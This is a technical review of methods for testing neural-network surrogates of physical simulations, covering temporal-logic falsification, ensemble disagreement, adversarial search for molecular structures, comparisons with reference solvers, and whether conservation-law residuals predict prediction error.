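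The simplest remedy is to divide each margin by the tolerance for its law, which puts all the clauses in comparable units. ForeSee avoids comparing clauses by working on one part of the formula at a time, using a tree search to choose the next part.

### Fields

A field has a value at every point, so an STL formula needs either a summary, such as the total energy, or one signal for every cell. Spatial logics add operators for location. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses one called STREL, whose operators include "somewhere" and "everywhere" within a given range of distances. These take the largest and smallest values over places, respectively, as "eventually" and "always" do over times.

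Changing the order of the operators can change whether a statement holds. Suppose a current carries two lumps of substance around the ring of four cells, and the concentrations change from (0.5, 2, 0.5, 2) to (2, 0.5, 2, 0.5). The statement "every cell is at or below 1 at some moment" holds, with a value of +0.5, but "at some moment every cell is at or below 1" fails, with a value of −1. *Qualitative and Quantitative Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties with SSTL* (2017) notes that an earlier logic, SpaTeL, allows spatial statements only as the basic building blocks of a formula. SpaTeL therefore cannot directly put "eventually" inside "everywhere".

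Some limits concern patterns that are hard to define cell by cell. *Learning Spatio-Temporal Specifications for Dynamical Systems* (2021) trains classifiers to recognize patterns such as large and small spots in a reaction-diffusion system, and uses the classifiers' scores in temporal logic formulas. One formula requires large spots to appear within 30 time units and last for 60, with no small spots in the first 60 time units. An adversarial search for violations of such a formula could succeed by fooling the classifier, even if the simulator's prediction were correct.

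### Failures from accumulated error

Suppose a network adds 0.1% to the energy at every step, whatever the input. The energy passes 1.05 times its starting value at step 49, so the formula holds for every input in a 40-step rollout and fails for every input in a 60-step rollout. The violation is real, but the search reveals only that the network drifts, which a single rollout would have shown.

Checking energy over a shorter window separates steady drift from unusual failures. The tester can add a signal for the ratio of the current energy to the energy ten steps earlier, and require it to stay below 1.05. Steady drift raises this ratio to only about 1.01, but an input that makes the energy jump by 6% in ten steps violates the limit. Starting some of the windows from solver states shows whether the jump happens even without accumulated error.

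A rollout can also satisfy a formula even when it has drifted far from the true trajectory. For networks that run inside a solver, *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* recommends comparing the run with a reference trajectory instead of only checking that it finishes.

### Testing the model, or testing with it

The same software can check whether a learned model obeys physics. It can also check whether a controller, such as a car's cruise control, does its job, using the learned model in place of the real machine.

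| | Testing the model | Using the model to test a controller |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | A law that every correct solution obeys | A requirement set by an engineer |
| Could the real system break it? | No | Yes |
| Meaning of a violation | The model is wrong | The controller failed, or the model is wrong |
| How to confirm it | Rule out noise and unfair inputs | Replay the input on the real system or a trusted solver |

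Baheri and Laguna Peralta tested the model by searching for negative concentrations, though only over a single step. Published work on temporal formulas mostly concerns controllers. *SPECOLA* (2026), for example, scores robots' behavior in simulation and uses the robustness values to select the few runs worth watching.

If the model's error is known to be small, a verdict on a controller in the model can also hold for the real controller, without a replay. For example, if a controller overshoots a temperature limit by 0.5 degrees in the model, and the model's temperature is never wrong by more than 0.2 degrees, the real controller must overshoot too. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) combines surrogates with a statistical method that uses past errors to set a margin for future ones. In its basic form, this method assumes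 that new inputs resemble the old ones, but a search for the worst case breaks that assumption.

A tester can also check the same trajectory against both kinds of formula. If the model creates energy out of nothing just before the controller fails, the model's error probably caused the failure.

### A levitating magnet

Kötz and colleagues used learned dynamics to test a neural network controller. The network adjusts the current in an electromagnet, which holds a magnet in the air, so that the magnet follows a target position. The main requirement is that whenever the magnet strays too far from the target, it returns within two seconds and then stays close for one second.

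Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Train a small neural network on all the experiments so far to predict how fast the state changes.
2. Fit a short formula to the network, since an optimizer can differentiate a formula exactly and quickly.
3. Find the target signal that minimizes the smoothed robustness value in the formula's dynamics.
4. Run that signal on the original system. If the requirement holds there, add the new trajectory to the training data and repeat.

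The original system was itself a conventional simulation. Kötz and colleagues ran ten trials for each requirement, with at most ten experiments per trial. The table compares their results with those of FReaK, another surrogate-based tool, in the 2024 falsification competition. It gives two means for FReaK, one for each of the competition's input signal formats.

| Requirement | Kötz and colleagues: successes | Mean experiments | FReaK: successes | Mean experiments |
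|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the target | 10 of 10 | 3.0 | 10 of 10 | 2.0 and 37.2 |
| Same, with a looser tolerance | 10 of 10 | 2.4 | 10 of 10 | 30.9 and 534 |
| Settling over three seconds | 6 of 10 | 4.8 | 10 of 10 | 192 and 165 |

The means leave out failed trials, so the 4.8 describes only the six that succeeded.

The model was accurate where the search relied on it. For one counterexample, the optimizer predicted a robustness value of −2.13, and the original system gave −2.01. When the method needed more than one round, it was usually because the optimizer had failed to finish rather than because the model was wrong.

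The comparison with other tools is less convincing. In the first two tests, the search could move the target every 0.2 seconds, and it found counterexamples by moving the target so often that the magnet never had time to settle. Khandait and colleagues report that the competition's 2026 rules require at least three seconds between jumps in one format and allow only three constant segments in the other. Many of these counterexamples might therefore be inadmissible in the competition, and they are weak evidence that the controller is badly designed.

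### The 2026 falsification competition

Eight tools entered this year's ARCH falsification competition, each with ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The organizers then replayed the reported inputs where their checking program allowed it. The table shows how many of the ten trials succeeded, and the mean number of simulations in those successful trials, for two requirements for a car with automatic transmission.

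| Tool | Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0 | 10 (472) |
| CRLFal | 10 (31) | 10 (53) |
| ForeSee | 8 (473) | 10 (252) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1) | 9 (317) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 5 (1,132) | 6 (782) |

GLLMPro uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to propose inputs. It broke the speed limit on the first attempt in every trial, while none of 15,000 random simulations did. But the prompts kept signal names such as "throttle" and "brake", which make full throttle an obvious first guess. On the less obvious second requirement, it succeeded no more often than random inputs. Ψ-TaLiRo's results may understate its ability, because it had to split its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the car.

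Khandait and colleagues declare no winner among the tools. No tool found an input that pushed a steam condenser's pressure outside the required range of 87 to 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. One method, Part-X, also estimates what share of inputs would cause a failure. For the condenser, its upper limit at 95% confidence was at most 0.0027%. But these limits can be unreliable. For a line of five cars that must keep their distance, Part-X gave an upper limit of zero even though it had found counterexamples in 19 of 20 trials.

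Several entries search a surrogate and then check the result on the original simulator. ARIsTEO does this for simulators that take hours per run, and it refines the surrogate after every false alarm. FlexiFal uses a decision tree that predicts the robustness value from the input. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains that the same project's neural-network surrogate can only be used to check whether the system reaches a given region, while the tree can be used with any STL formula.

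Five of the benchmarks come closer to testing the model itself. Each is a model trained on traces that satisfy an STL formula, such as "b stays below 20 for 24 seconds". Tools found counterexamples for four of the five, in all ten trials for three of them and in at most three trials for the fourth. If the tests use the same formula as the training traces, as the description suggests, then training only on traces that satisfy the formula did not prevent these four models from violating it. The competition's checking program does not yet support these five benchmarks, so the counterexamples have not been independently confirmed.

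## Disagreement among models and with a reference solver

Checking an invariant can't reveal an error that satisfies it, such as the flat prediction (1.81, 1.81, 1.81, 1.81) for the decaying ring with input (1, 2, 3, 2). A separately trained network would probably predict something else, and the difference would show that at least one of the two predictions is wrong.

A search can use disagreement between simulators without anyone stating a physical law. One method is to train several similar networks and look for inputs where their predictions differ most. Another is differential testing, a software engineering technique in which independently built programs are run on the same input and their outputs compared. A surrogate can be compared with the reference solver, a coarser solver or a surrogate built differently.

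### The spread of an ensemble

An ensemble, or committee, is a group of M networks that differ only in their random starting weights or in which part of the data they trained on. If N̄(a) is their mean prediction for input a, their spread is

σ²(a) = (1/M) Σ ‖Nₘ(a) − N̄(a)‖²

Many papers divide by M − 1 instead, which makes little difference for large ensembles. If S(a) is the correct solution, then

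(1/M) Σ ‖Nₘ(a) − S(a)‖² = σ²(a) + ‖N̄(a) − S(a)‖²

The left side is the networks' average squared error. It can't be smaller than the spread, so a large spread proves there is an error, even with no solver available. The last term is the error the networks share, which can't be found by comparing them with each other.

Suppose three networks predict 2.70, 2.76 and 2.82 for the third cell of the ring. Their mean is 2.76 and their variance is 0.0024. The correct value is 2.715, so the average squared error is 0.0044, and the squared error of the mean accounts for nearly half of it.

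Each query runs all M networks once, and backpropagates through each of them if the search uses gradients. Training the extra networks usually takes more compute than the queries. Measures of uncertainty that need only one network take less compute, but for networks that simulate atoms they don't consistently do better than ensembles, according to *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles* (2023).

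### Molecules on which the networks disagree

Networks that simulate atoms predict the energy of an arrangement, and the forces follow from how the energy changes as the atoms move. The reference is usually a quantum-mechanical calculation, which can take hours. A search that only maximized the spread would soon push atoms into each other, where the networks disagree wildly but real molecules never go. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, therefore weight the spread by how probable the shape is:

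maximize exp(−Ē(x)/kT) σ_F²(x)

Here x is the list of atomic positions, Ē the ensemble's mean energy, σ_F² the spread of its forces, T a temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. They use forces because the spread of the energies was a poorer guide to where the networks lacked data. The method repeats four steps:

1. Train five networks on the data collected so far.
2. Start from known shapes and move the atoms by gradient ascent on the score.
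3. Run the reference calculation on the shapes found.
4. Add the results to the training data.

The first test used a simple energy formula with two valleys and training data from only one of them. The first ensemble predicted a single valley, but its models disagreed about the region where the other should be, which led the search there. In more than 100 repetitions, retraining on random changes instead of the search's results gave a median error two to three times as high, despite using more data.

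The second test was on ammonia, whose nitrogen atom can pass through the plane of the three hydrogens like an umbrella turning inside out. Training began with 78 shapes, and each round of searching added 30. The first ensemble underestimated the energy barrier for this motion by about 1 kcal/mol, and the second was within 0.25. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues then ran 100 short simulations at each of six temperatures. None of the first ensemble's simulations remained stable, compared with 83% for the third ensemble and 63% for one trained on random distortions. They used physical limits as the final check, counting a simulation as unstable if hydrogens came too close together or too far apart, or if the energy fell below its known minimum.

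The probability weight probably did little in the ammonia test, where kT was set to 20 kcal/mol so that the spread would dominate the search. That corresponds to about 10,000 K, whereas the simulations ran at 500 to 1,000 K. The weight also relies on the networks' predicted energies, so it overstates the probability of any shape whose energy they all underestimate.

For alanine dipeptide, a more flexible molecule, the search rotated two bonds instead of moving atoms one by one. After several rounds, the simulations were stable for longer, except when they started near a high-energy region. The search had found shapes in that region, but Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues discarded those with extremely high energies because these interfered with training.

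### Simulations that drift towards their own errors

A molecular simulation can run into bad predictions even when nobody is searching for them. Cubuk and Schoenholz (2020), in *Adversarial Forces of Physical Models*, explain this with the gradient of the squared energy error. If E_N and F_N are the network's energy and forces, and E_S and F_S the reference's, the error grows fastest in the direction

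A = 2(E_N − E_S)(F_S − F_N)

Near a stable arrangement, the true forces F_S are almost zero, so A points either along F_N or directly against it. A simulation pushes the atoms along F_N, which lowers the predicted energy but hardly changes the true energy. If the network underestimates the energy, the error grows. If it overestimates the energy, the error first shrinks and may then grow again as an underestimate.

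They tested a network for silica trained on the BKS potential, a hand-built energy formula that is quick to evaluate. The network's test error was 5.1 meV per atom. Moving the atoms in a random direction raised the error to 6.8, while moving them equally far along A raised it to 42.0. When they followed the network's forces downhill for 30 steps, as chemists do to find stable structures, the error grew to more than five times the test error. An optimizer that designs parts through a surrogate has the same problem.

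Cubuk and Schoenholz found similar behavior when they compared the BKS potential, which has only 12 parameters, with quantum-mechanical calculations, so the effect isn't limited to neural networks. Training a network on forces as well as energies, which is now common, weakened the alignment between F_N and A, but the alignment remained strong near stable arrangements.

### Aiming for a chosen error

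Later work has tried to control how large the errors on the selected structures are. Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, point out that the spread usually understates the error, and correct it with the formula

σ_cal = a σᵇ

They fit a and b to structures whose correct forces are known. They then search for structures where σ_cal equals a chosen target, such as 100 meV/Å, rather than maximizing it. This keeps the search where the calibration is reliable.

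With calibration, the search found liquid water structures on which an ensemble of 20 networks had a mean force error close to the target. Without calibration, the errors were about twice the target. The calibrated search also missed targets above about 200 meV/Å, where there were few examples to fit. A few networks were enough to run the search, but calibration needed about ten.

Cezar and colleagues then trained new networks starting from a single water structure. With one architecture, all the networks ran stably for two nanoseconds after training on about 80 structures. An older architecture needed 220 to 350 structures. They compare these results with an earlier study that used 10,000 structures and whose simulations ran stably for an average of only 0.25 nanoseconds. But that study simulated a different model of water under different conditions, so we can't tell how much of the reduction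 in training structures came from the search.

### Comparing with a solver

A coarse solver is a cheap reference, but part of any disagreement may be its own error. If C is the coarse solver, the triangle inequality gives

‖N(a) − S(a)‖ ≥ ‖N(a) − C(a)‖ − ‖C(a) − S(a)‖

Suppose a network multiplies each cell of the decaying ring by 0.915, while a coarse solver multiplies it by 0.900 in one simple step, a difference of 0.015. Two half-steps of the same solver multiply each cell by 0.95², or 0.9025. Halving the step roughly halves this solver's error, so the remaining error is about as large as the 0.0025 change, and the correct factor must be near 0.905. The coarse solver's error therefore accounts for about 0.005 of the original disagreement, and the network's error for about 0.010.

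When the search uses the reference solver to maximize the true error, the gradient is

∇ ½‖N(a) − S(a)‖² = (J_N − J_S)ᵀ (N(a) − S(a))

where J_N and J_S are the matrices of derivatives of the network and the solver with respect to the input. The program never has to compute J_S itself, only the product of its transpose with the error. For a solver that takes many time steps, it gets this product by backpropagating through each step, as it would through a network's rollout. For a steady problem, one further solve of a linear system is enough. If the solver can't provide derivatives, estimating them by finite differences on a 256 × 256 grid would take 131,072 solver runs per search step, as Sun calculates.

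Sun's experiments compare searches that use different references. Each number in the table is the distance between the network's output and the solver's on the search's final input, averaged over 20 or 50 inputs.

| Problem | Allowed change | Compared with network's original prediction | Compared with solver's original output | Compared with solver's new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
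| Burgers | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Porous flow | 100 cells | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Porous flow | 875 cells | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 |
| Navier–Stokes | 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 |

On Burgers' equation, allowing a change eight times as large gave the first two searches no advantage. They found inputs that changed the output a great deal, but the network's predictions mostly followed the change in the correct output. On the porous-flow problem, Sun also tried a search that maximized the residual. The error stayed near 0.025 whether the search could change 100 cells or 875, so the search did not find worse predictions by increasing the residual.

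The better search takes more computing time. On Burgers' equation, one step for 50 inputs took 0.008 seconds with the network alone, 0.17 seconds when the solver also ran, and 0.63 seconds with the solver's derivative. The differences were much smaller on the steady porous-flow problem, where the same three steps took 0.043, 0.055 and 0.078 seconds for 20 inputs. A Navier–Stokes step took 7.2 seconds and nearly 21 GiB of memory for a single input. Saving only some of the solver's states and recomputing the others cut the memory to 5.3 GiB and raised the time to 8.3 seconds.

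### Retraining on the failures

Once the solver has run on an input where the network fails, its output can serve as training data. Sun describes this as distillation, with the solver as teacher and the network as student. The label has to be the solver's output for the changed input. In one control on Burgers' equation, Sun changed inputs at random but kept the original outputs as labels. After retraining on these pairs, an attack raised the network's loss by 0.043, compared with 0.009 before retraining. After retraining on the failures that the full search found, with correct labels, an attack raised the loss by 0.003.

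The full search also improved accuracy on new kinds of input. After 7.4 hours of training on Burgers' equation, it gave a relative error of 2.3% on shifted test sets, compared with 4.0% when the search used the solver's output but not its derivative, and 4.3% when it compared the network only with itself. But the full search did not produce the most accurate network on the original porous-flow data, so the gain on unusual inputs came with some loss of accuracy on ordinary ones.

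For Navier–Stokes, Sun could run only six rounds. A full training run of 500 passes through the data would have taken an estimated 446 days on one GPU. After the six rounds, the error had fallen on 1,015 of 1,442 test sets and had not improved on the other 427.

Differential evolution needs no derivatives from the solver. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) used it to find where adding a smooth bump to the input most disrupts a DeepONet for Burgers' equation. They began with 50 solver runs and added 20 at a time up to 600. At least 30% of each new batch were ordinary inputs, and this share rose when accuracy on ordinary inputs fell. They also tried a denoising layer that compresses the input before it reaches the network. All the networks in the table were trained on 600 solver runs.

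| Training inputs | Denoising layer | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth only | No | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Smooth and random bumps | No | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Smooth only | Yes | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Chosen by the search | No | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Chosen by the search | Yes | 1.21% | 0.83% |

They call the results preliminary, and there are other reasons for caution. The networks with searched data trained for 200 passes, then another 100 after every batch. If the others stopped at 200, as the description suggests, longer training may explain some of the improvement. In the last row, the error under attack is also lower than the ordinary error. The attack is allowed to add a bump of size zero, which leaves the input unchanged, so a successful search for the largest error could never return less than the ordinary error. Either the two errors come from different inputs, or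 the attack failed to find the worst bump. The attacks also use the same family of bumps as the training data, so the low errors are little evidence of how the networks handle other changes to the input.

A program can also choose training inputs by their residuals, without an attack. In *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning*, Polanska, Gopakumar and colleagues (2026) give an FNO many candidate inputs and favor those whose predicted trajectories have the largest average residual. The natural size of the residual depends on the viscosity, so they divide each score by the residual of the solver run with the most similar parameters. On Burgers' equation and a two-dimensional compressible flow, the FNO reached the same accuracy with fewer solver runs than with randomly chosen inputs.

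That result does not necessarily contradict Sun's failed residual search, because the tasks differ. Polanska and colleagues rank ready-made, realistic inputs, while Sun's optimizer could rearrange the material cell by cell. The Polanska method did about as well as one that selects inputs for variety without using the equation. It was not compared with ensemble spread, so the experiments don't show which of the two selects better training data.

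### When everything agrees and is wrong

The main objection to ensembles is that networks trained on the same data can learn the same mistake. If every training run for the ring used too low a decay rate, a thousand networks would all predict 0.92. They may also all fail on some kind of input because the data leave it out or because their common architecture can't represent it.

Cezar and colleagues' water results give an idea of how large shared errors can be. Without calibration, the error was about twice the spread, so the average squared error was about four times σ². By the identity above, roughly three quarters of that squared error was common to the whole ensemble. The structures were chosen because the networks disagreed on them. A search for large spread would miss any structure on which the networks agreed but were badly wrong.

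Calibration corrects for the average shared error but can't identify the inputs where the shared error is unusually large. Networks with different architectures or training sets should share fewer mistakes. Checking an invariant such as total mass can catch some of the mistakes they still share, since networks can agree on a prediction that creates mass.

The reference solver has errors too. Cezar and colleagues note that modern networks often reproduce quantum-mechanical data with errors far smaller than those of the quantum method that produced the data. Comparing a network with that method therefore shows only how well the network reproduces it. Testing predictions about real molecules requires a more accurate method or an experiment.

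An optimizer can also exploit the reference solver's errors, because its objective is to increase disagreement, whichever program is wrong. For Burgers and Navier–Stokes, Sun's full search produced input changes with visibly more short waves than the other searches did. Solvers on a fixed grid tend to be least accurate on short waves, so such inputs are worth rerunning on a finer grid. If the solver's output moves towards the network's prediction, at least part of the disagreement came from the solver.

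### An order of work

These methods require such different amounts of computation that it makes sense to run the faster ones first and use the solver only on the inputs that remain.

| Check | Cost per input | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | One or two network runs | Errors that obey the laws |
| Ensemble spread | One run of each network | Errors that the networks share |
| Coarse solver | One short solver run | Errors smaller than its own |
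| Reference solver | One full solver run | Its own errors |

An input that passes one check should still go through the next, because each check misses different errors. A tester might search separately for inputs that produce large physical violations and inputs on which the models disagree widely, remove inadmissible inputs and near-duplicates, and run the coarse solver on the worst inputs from both lists.

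Suppose there is time for 20 full solver runs, which would take 15 to 30 hours for the heat exchanger that Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues studied. Twelve could go to the inputs that look worst, to check whether the network is wrong there. The other eight could go to inputs chosen at random from those that passed every fast check. These eight would give a first, rough estimate of how often the network is wrong on inputs that pass the checks, which no search for large violations or large spread can measure.

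All 20 results can then go into the training data, but those inputs are no longer a fair test of the retrained network. The next round needs new starting points and preferably a different kind of change, since a network that has learned to handle smooth bumps may still fail on a steep front.

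## Does a broken law signal a wrong prediction?

Checking an invariant takes far less time than running a solver, so it would help testers if the predictions with the largest violations were also the least accurate. Testers can use algebra to work out how much of an error a given check can detect, but they need experiments to learn which errors real networks make.

### From the residual to the error

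A linear equation has the form Lu = f. Here u is the unknown field, f contains the known sources, starting values and boundary values, and L is everything the equation does to u, such as taking derivatives. If a network predicts û, its error is e = û − u and its residual is

r = Lû − f = Lû − Lu = Le

The residual is therefore L applied to the error. Reversing L recovers the error, so

‖e‖ ≤ K‖r‖

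where the stability constant K is the most that reversing L can magnify a field. For anyone who knows K, a small residual guarantees a small error.

K varies greatly between problems. On the decaying ring, each cell's error starts at zero and obeys ∂e/∂t + λe = r. If λ is 0.1 per step and the residual never exceeds 0.01, the error after 50 steps is at most 0.1, because old errors decay along with the substance. If the substance grew at the same rate, as bacteria might, the same residual could produce an error of 14.7. K also has to cover the worst case, which is why Hsiang and colleagues' certified limit for the Helmholtz equation was so far above the actual error.

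Solving Le = r for e would give the error itself instead of a limit on it, but for a linear problem this takes as much work as solving the original equation. For nonlinear problems, *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (Singh, Cao and colleagues, 2026) saves work by replacing the equation with its linear approximation at the network's prediction and solving that once.

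Suppose a tank receives a substance at a rate of 2 and loses it at a rate of u², where u is the concentration. At steady state, u² = 2. If a network predicts u = 1.5, the residual is 1.5² − 2 = 0.25. The slope of u² at 1.5 is 3, so dividing the residual by the slope gives an estimated error of 0.083, compared with an actual error of 1.5 − √2 ≈ 0.086.

Singh and colleagues prove that, averaged over inputs, the estimate is off by at most

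(γM/2) × the average squared error of the prediction

where γ limits how much the linearized equation can magnify a residual and M limits how fast the slope changes. In the tank, γ is 1/3 and M is 2, so the limit is 0.0025, which is also the actual difference. The estimate is therefore excellent when the prediction is already good and may be useless when it is bad. They trained a correction on such estimates, and the corrected networks came closer to the reference solver than standard ones did, with half as many full simulations. Someone still has to write a program that solves the linearized equation, so this is a much bigger undertaking than adding up the cells.

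### What a total can reveal

Leaving out the cell width, the violation of a conserved total is V = |Σ eᵢ|, where eᵢ is the prediction's error in cell i. On a grid of N cells, the root mean square error must be at least V/N. The first bad prediction on the ring, (−0.05, 1.95, 2.80, 1.70), had V = 0.84, so its root mean square error had to be at least 0.21, and it was 0.49.

A correct total puts no limit on the errors in individual cells, because errors of any size can add up to zero. An error on a 256 × 256 grid has 65,536 independent components, and the total measures only one of them.

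Adding more invariants rules out more wrong predictions, but a prediction can satisfy every invariant in a set and still be very wrong. Suppose a network for the decaying ring computes the correct next state and then shifts it by two cells. For the input (1, 2, 3, 2), it predicts (2.715, 1.81, 0.905, 1.81) instead of (0.905, 1.81, 2.715, 1.81), a relative error of 67%.

- **Mass:** the total is 7.24, as it should be.
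- **Positivity:** every cell is positive.
- **Rotation:** turning the input by one place turns the prediction by one place.
- **Reflection:** mirroring the input mirrors the prediction, because two cells to the left and two cells to the right are the same place on a ring of four.

The network passes these tests on every admissible input, so even an exhaustive search would find no violation.

A tester can catch the mistake if the network takes the length of the time step as an input. As the step shrinks to zero, the prediction must approach the input state. If this network still moves everything by two cells, it predicts (3, 2, 1, 2) for a step of zero length. The tester could also compare one long step with two short steps that cover the same time, because the two short steps would return the substance to its starting place and the long step would not. Neither test works if the network's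 time step is fixed.

The residual would also show the mistake, because the first cell rises from 1 to 2.715 under an equation that allows only decay. But the tester has to know that there is no current, because with a current of two cells per step the prediction would be exactly right.

### Laws built into the network

When a network obeys a law by construction, testing that law gives no information about accuracy. Yadav and colleagues' projection keeps the total fixed to machine precision, and would do so even for a network with random weights, so the violation is practically the same for good and bad predictions.

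Chin (2026) gives an extreme case in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*. A standard FNO is translation-equivariant by design, so it passes a translation test even before training. On flow through a porous material with fixed pressures at the edges, Chin's standard FNO had a relative error of 63%. Adding each point's coordinates to the input broke the symmetry and cut the error to 1%.

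The FNO's translation symmetry caused the error. If the material is uniform, shifting it changes nothing, so the FNO must predict the same pressure everywhere. But the correct pressure slopes from one edge to the other. When it falls linearly from 1 to 0, the best constant prediction is ½, which has a relative error of 50%. A careful tester would not apply the translation test here. The test is valid on a periodic domain, but an FNO of this kind would pass it there even without training.

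### Energy drift in molecular simulations

Chemists often check whether a simulation of an isolated molecule keeps its total energy constant. Many networks compute forces as the slopes of a single learned energy function. A simulation that uses these forces conserves the learned energy, apart from time-stepping errors, even if the function is wrong.

A stricter check uses the reference energy, which takes quantum-mechanical calculations. In *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026) start from the identity

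dH/dt = Σ vᵢ · (Fᵢ − Fᵢ*)

where H is the reference energy, vᵢ the velocity of atom i, Fᵢ the surrogate's force on it and Fᵢ* the correct force. Only the part of the force error that points along the motion changes the energy. If an atom moves to the right at speed 1, a false force of 0.5 upwards adds nothing to the drift at that moment, and a false force of 0.1 to the right adds 0.1.

One test used a model of 474 atoms where lithium metal meets a battery electrolyte. A constant correction made the surrogate's forces exactly right at the start. The simulation then ran twice from the same structure with the same kinetic energy, but with the atoms moving in different directions. After 0.25 femtoseconds, the largest force error on any atom was 11.6% greater in one run than in the other, but the energy had changed by 36.1% less. The same happened with a second starting structure, where the force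 error was 19.4% larger and the energy changed by 12.7% less.

Errors on different atoms can also cancel. In one run, the oxygen atom with the largest force error changed the energy in the opposite direction from the total change. In another, the carbon atom with the largest force error contributed only 1.2% of the total change.

These runs lasted a few femtoseconds at most, so they can't show how well drift tracks force errors over a simulation of normal length. But the identity holds for any length, so a drift in the reference energy proves that the forces were wrong somewhere. Even if that energy stays constant, the forces may be wrong by an unknown amount.

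### Shock waves in copper

These examples show that checking for violations can miss large errors, but real networks may rarely make such errors. Jekel, Sterbentz and colleagues (2022) looked for a relationship between violations and errors in practice in *Using Conservation Laws to Infer Deep Learning Model Accuracy of Richtmyer-Meshkov Instabilities*. A Richtmyer-Meshkov instability occurs when a shock wave crosses a rippled surface and the ripples grow into jets.

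Jekel and colleagues ran 1,626 simulations of a copper plate hitting a copper target at 2 km/s, varying three numbers that describe the ripples. They trained a network to predict the density and velocity at any moment from those three numbers and the time. They left a tenth of the simulations out of training and used them to compare the network's prediction error with three violations of physical law.

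| Check | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Continuity equation, no penalty in training | 0.08 |
| Continuity equation, with a penalty in training | −0.06 |
| Change in total mass over time | about 0.2 |
| Change in "total momentum" over time | about 0.15 |

The continuity equation, ∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0, where ρ is the density and u the velocity, expresses conservation of mass at every point. With about 160 simulations, chance would often produce a correlation between violation and error at least as large as 0.08. A correlation of 0.2 is probably real, but it means the violation accounts for only 4% of the variation in error.

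The paper's formula for the "momentum" row averages ∇·(ρu) over the domain, which measures the net flow of mass through the boundary. Total momentum would be the sum of ρu itself. If the program used the printed formula, all three checks concern mass, and the experiment did not test momentum.

The training runs are further evidence that violation and error can move in opposite directions. With a penalty for violating the continuity equation, the violation fell more than a hundredfold, but the test error was about 3% higher. Without the penalty, the violation fell for about 150 passes through the data and then rose again, while the errors in density and velocity kept falling. Jekel and colleagues also found that too strong a penalty made the network predict zero density and velocity everywhere, which satisfies the continuity equation exactly.

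### Airflow past wings

*NeuroForge* reports a more favorable result for the residual. Its main data are about 1,000 simulations of airflow past airfoils, 200 of them for testing. The residual combines three equations, one for mass and two for momentum, evaluated on a 128 × 128 grid. Each prediction's score is its average residual. The rank correlation compares the predictions' order by residual with their order by error, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

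| Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Transolver, which uses attention | 0.61 |
| MeshGraphNets | 0.85 |
| Grid network based on the FNO | 0.40 |
| Grid network, trained without a residual penalty | 0.61 |
| Grid network, with a learned correction | 0.83 |
| Grid network, tested on new wing angles | 0.31 |
| FNO for slow, smooth flow past blunt bodies | 0.77 |

The correlation was positive in every case, which is good evidence that the residual is informative about accuracy on problems like these. When the predictions of five Transolvers were averaged, the residual was also good at identifying the least accurate tenth of the averaged predictions. A random prediction from that tenth had a larger residual than a random one from the rest 87% of the time. Rejecting the 10% of predictions with the largest residuals gave about two thirds of the improvement that rejecting the least accurate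 10% would have given.

The spread of the five networks did slightly better than the residual, at 89%, and combining the two gave 91%. The residual's advantage is speed, since the whole check took about a millisecond, compared with nearly four seconds for a prediction.

A network with a high correlation can still be inaccurate. The learned correction raised the grid network's correlation from 0.40 to 0.83, but it more than doubled the mean squared error in vertical velocity and raised the error in pressure by 57%. Large, varied errors are easier to rank, which *NeuroForge* gives as one reason for MeshGraphNets' high score.

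The paper's own figures only weakly support its further claim that the residual shows where a prediction is wrong. Within a single field, the rank correlation between residual and error was about 0.2 for individual cells and about 0.3 after averaging over patches of 16 × 16 cells. The residual is much more useful for identifying which predictions to distrust than for locating the bad region within one.

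### Lowering the residual

Training the grid network to reduce its residual did not consistently improve its predictions, even if a large residual indicates a large error. Adding the residual to the training objective raised the mean squared error in horizontal velocity from 2.0 to 3.5, although it halved the error in pressure on the wing's surface.

A second network, trained to move predictions towards the solver's fields, corrected the grid network's output step by step. The table shows the results.

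| Correction steps | Mean squared error in horizontal velocity | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.92 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 2.58 | 0.62 |

The predictions became more accurate as their residuals rose. These results come from a single trained network and a procedure that was not designed to minimize the residual, so the table shows only that more accurate predictions can have larger residuals.

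Results were better in another of the paper's experiments, in which the program shortened each correction to a Transolver's prediction until the correction no longer raised the residual. The shortened correction reduced the error in 89% of cases, by a median of 5.8%. A network trained on correct answers determined the direction of each correction, and the residual only limited its length.

### The residual of a correct solution

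*NeuroForge* explains these results with what it calls the residual-floor theorem. The solver's own field has a nonzero residual r* on the coarse grid. For a prediction with a small error e, the residual is approximately

R(û) ≈ r* + Le

where L is now the linear approximation of the equations near the correct solution.

Suppose a prediction is a single number, L = 1, and the correct prediction has a residual of r* = 0.2. Errors of 1 and 2 then give residuals of 1.2 and 2.2, so the larger error has the larger residual. But an error of −0.1 gives a residual of 0.1, and reducing that residual to zero changes the error to −0.2, doubling its size. The residual is therefore a good guide to error when Le is much larger than r*, but misleading when they are about the same size.

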